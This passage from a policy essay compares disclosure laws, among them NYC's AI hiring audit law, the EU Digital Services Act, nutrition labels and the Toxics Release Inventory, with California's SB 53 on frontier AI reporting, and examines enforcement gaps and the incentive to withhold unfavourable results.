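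For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. None of the audits contained enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply, the kind of failure Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect.

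The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have decided that the law did not cover how they used it. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

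The title of *Null Compliance* refers to cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a breach. A missing audit also gives readers little reason to assume bad news, since many of the employers that published none may have nothing to report.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told interviewers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers had a motive to withhold low ratios, which could be evidence in a discrimination case costing much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. *Null Compliance* could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, though one had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the study began.

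The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The agency received only two complaints in two years, and three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

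These failures made each other worse. The Comptroller noted in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that applicants often don't know software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The agency also had trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI. It has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

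A law can require companies to hire an auditor without specifying what the auditor must do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left open how auditors get access to an algorithm, which evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Illinois's audits of frontier developers could vary just as widely unless officials settle those questions before 2028.

### A right to the underlying data

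The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some outsiders a right to request data. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, undergo independent audits and publish reports on both. Under Article 40, a national regulator can vet researchers and then require a platform to give them internal data for studying those risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results public.

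A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way of providing suitable data. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act gives independent researchers a comparable right. If either did, the biologist who doubts Northfield's written exam could apply to see the transcripts under secure conditions and publish her conclusions without the dangerous details.

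Researchers could not use the vetting route until October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, and a year is a short time to vet applicants, obtain data and complete a study. The Act also requires platforms to give researchers access to data that are already public, and the European Commission has enforced this duty. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The case took two years to reach that fine, so a right to data may be little help in a dispute about a model that its developer will replace within months.

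### What food labels suggest about training data

AI policymakers often cite nutrition labels as a model. Shen and colleagues examine whether the labels are a good one and identify three gaps between a disclosure law and its purpose.

The specification gap occurs when a law requires the wrong information for its aim. California's AB 2013, for example, requires a general description of the training datasets. An author can't learn from that whether a developer trained a model on her book. She needs to be able to ask about that book and get a yes or no. SB 53 has a similar gap, since it is meant to reduce catastrophic risk but lets a developer summarise its tests too briefly for an expert to judge them.

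The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies disclose or checks what they write. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors can sue over false claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did against Coca-Cola. Rival AI developers would have the skill to test each other's claims about released models, although a company with similar weaknesses might prefer not to challenge a rival.

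Shen and colleagues also describe an incentive much like the one in New York. A developer that fully describes its training data may give copyright owners evidence against it, so it may rationally disclose too little and risk the smaller penalty for doing so. Developers could face the same incentive under SB 53 if a candid account of a weak safeguard became evidence in a negligence case.

The third gap, in impact, is between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues recommend that disclosure laws name one responsible agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. By these standards, SB 53 is better than AB 2013, because it gives enforcement to the attorney general and sets its own penalty.

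### The conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in these cases, and SB 53 meets them only in part.

| Law | Standard measure | Independent data | Audience able to act | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Air monitors, for some chemicals | Neighbours, campaigners, state officials | Penalties for not reporting, but rarely for misreporting |
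| Hygiene grades | One letter, though inspectors differ | Inspectors' scores | Diners | High where display is compulsory |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios | Auditors whom employers hire | Applicants, if they find the audit | Often lower than the cost of publishing a bad result |
| Nutrition labels | Amounts of each nutrient | Little official checking | Shoppers and competitors | Low |
| Digital Services Act | None for most risks | Data for vetted researchers | Researchers and the Commission | Fines of up to 6 percent of turnover |
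| SB 53 | None for severe risks | Mostly tests that developers permit | The attorney general and the press | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

A standard measure mainly helps people who object that a company is doing too little, because they can point to another company that does better. It does not ensure that the reported figures are accurate. Campaigners used the Toxics Release Inventory effectively for years, but the EPA inspected only about 3 percent of firms annually, so nobody could be sure how much of the reported decline in releases was real.

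Outsiders need independent data to challenge the accuracy of a disclosure, and it matters where those data come from. Los Angeles inspectors did not need a restaurant's permission, while New York employers could choose their auditor and, in practice, hide the result. METR's tests of frontier models fall somewhere between these cases, because METR refuses payment but usually needs the developer's cooperation.

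Disclosure can work through a small audience. The refinery study points to state and local governments as the audience that acted, and frontier AI documents may likewise matter most when a few experts use them to brief a legislator or an attorney general. But companies have to face worse consequences for withholding results than for publishing bad ones. Otherwise, the companies with the worst results have the most reason to publish nothing, and readers see only the better results.

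### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A dangerous AI model is more like a polluting factory than a dirty restaurant. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding the restaurant, but someone else can still use the model to attack a customer who avoids it. A factory's neighbours also bear a risk that they didn't choose and can't escape by shopping elsewhere.

Pollution is also easier to measure. A pound of lead was the same in 1995 as in 1988, but a test that challenged last year's AI models may be too easy for this year's. Annual figures are adequate for a factory that runs the same machinery for a decade, but AI developers can release new models much more often than once a year. Anthropic, for example, released two leading models within three weeks in September 2026.

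Details of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker, whereas publishing a factory's emissions doesn't help anyone else pollute. The inventory's openness is therefore a poor guide to how much test material a developer should release. The Digital Services Act's access for vetted researchers may be a better one.

Researchers also cannot easily count the harm that AI laws prevent. Food poisoning is common, yet hospital admissions varied too much for Ho and colleagues to rule out a substantial effect from hygiene grades. AI catastrophes should be much rarer, so a decade without one would not show that SB 53 had worked. Researchers would have to look for earlier effects, such as whether developers run more demanding tests or delay releases when a safeguard fails.

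Large frontier AI developers are easier to monitor than the organisations covered by earlier laws because there are so few of them. One small watchdog group can read all their frameworks and notice when one is missing, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory covers more than 21,000 facilities and Local Law 144 covers an unknown number of employers. But when a developer updates a model without a new report or files no incident report, outsiders can't tell whether it owed one, as in New York.
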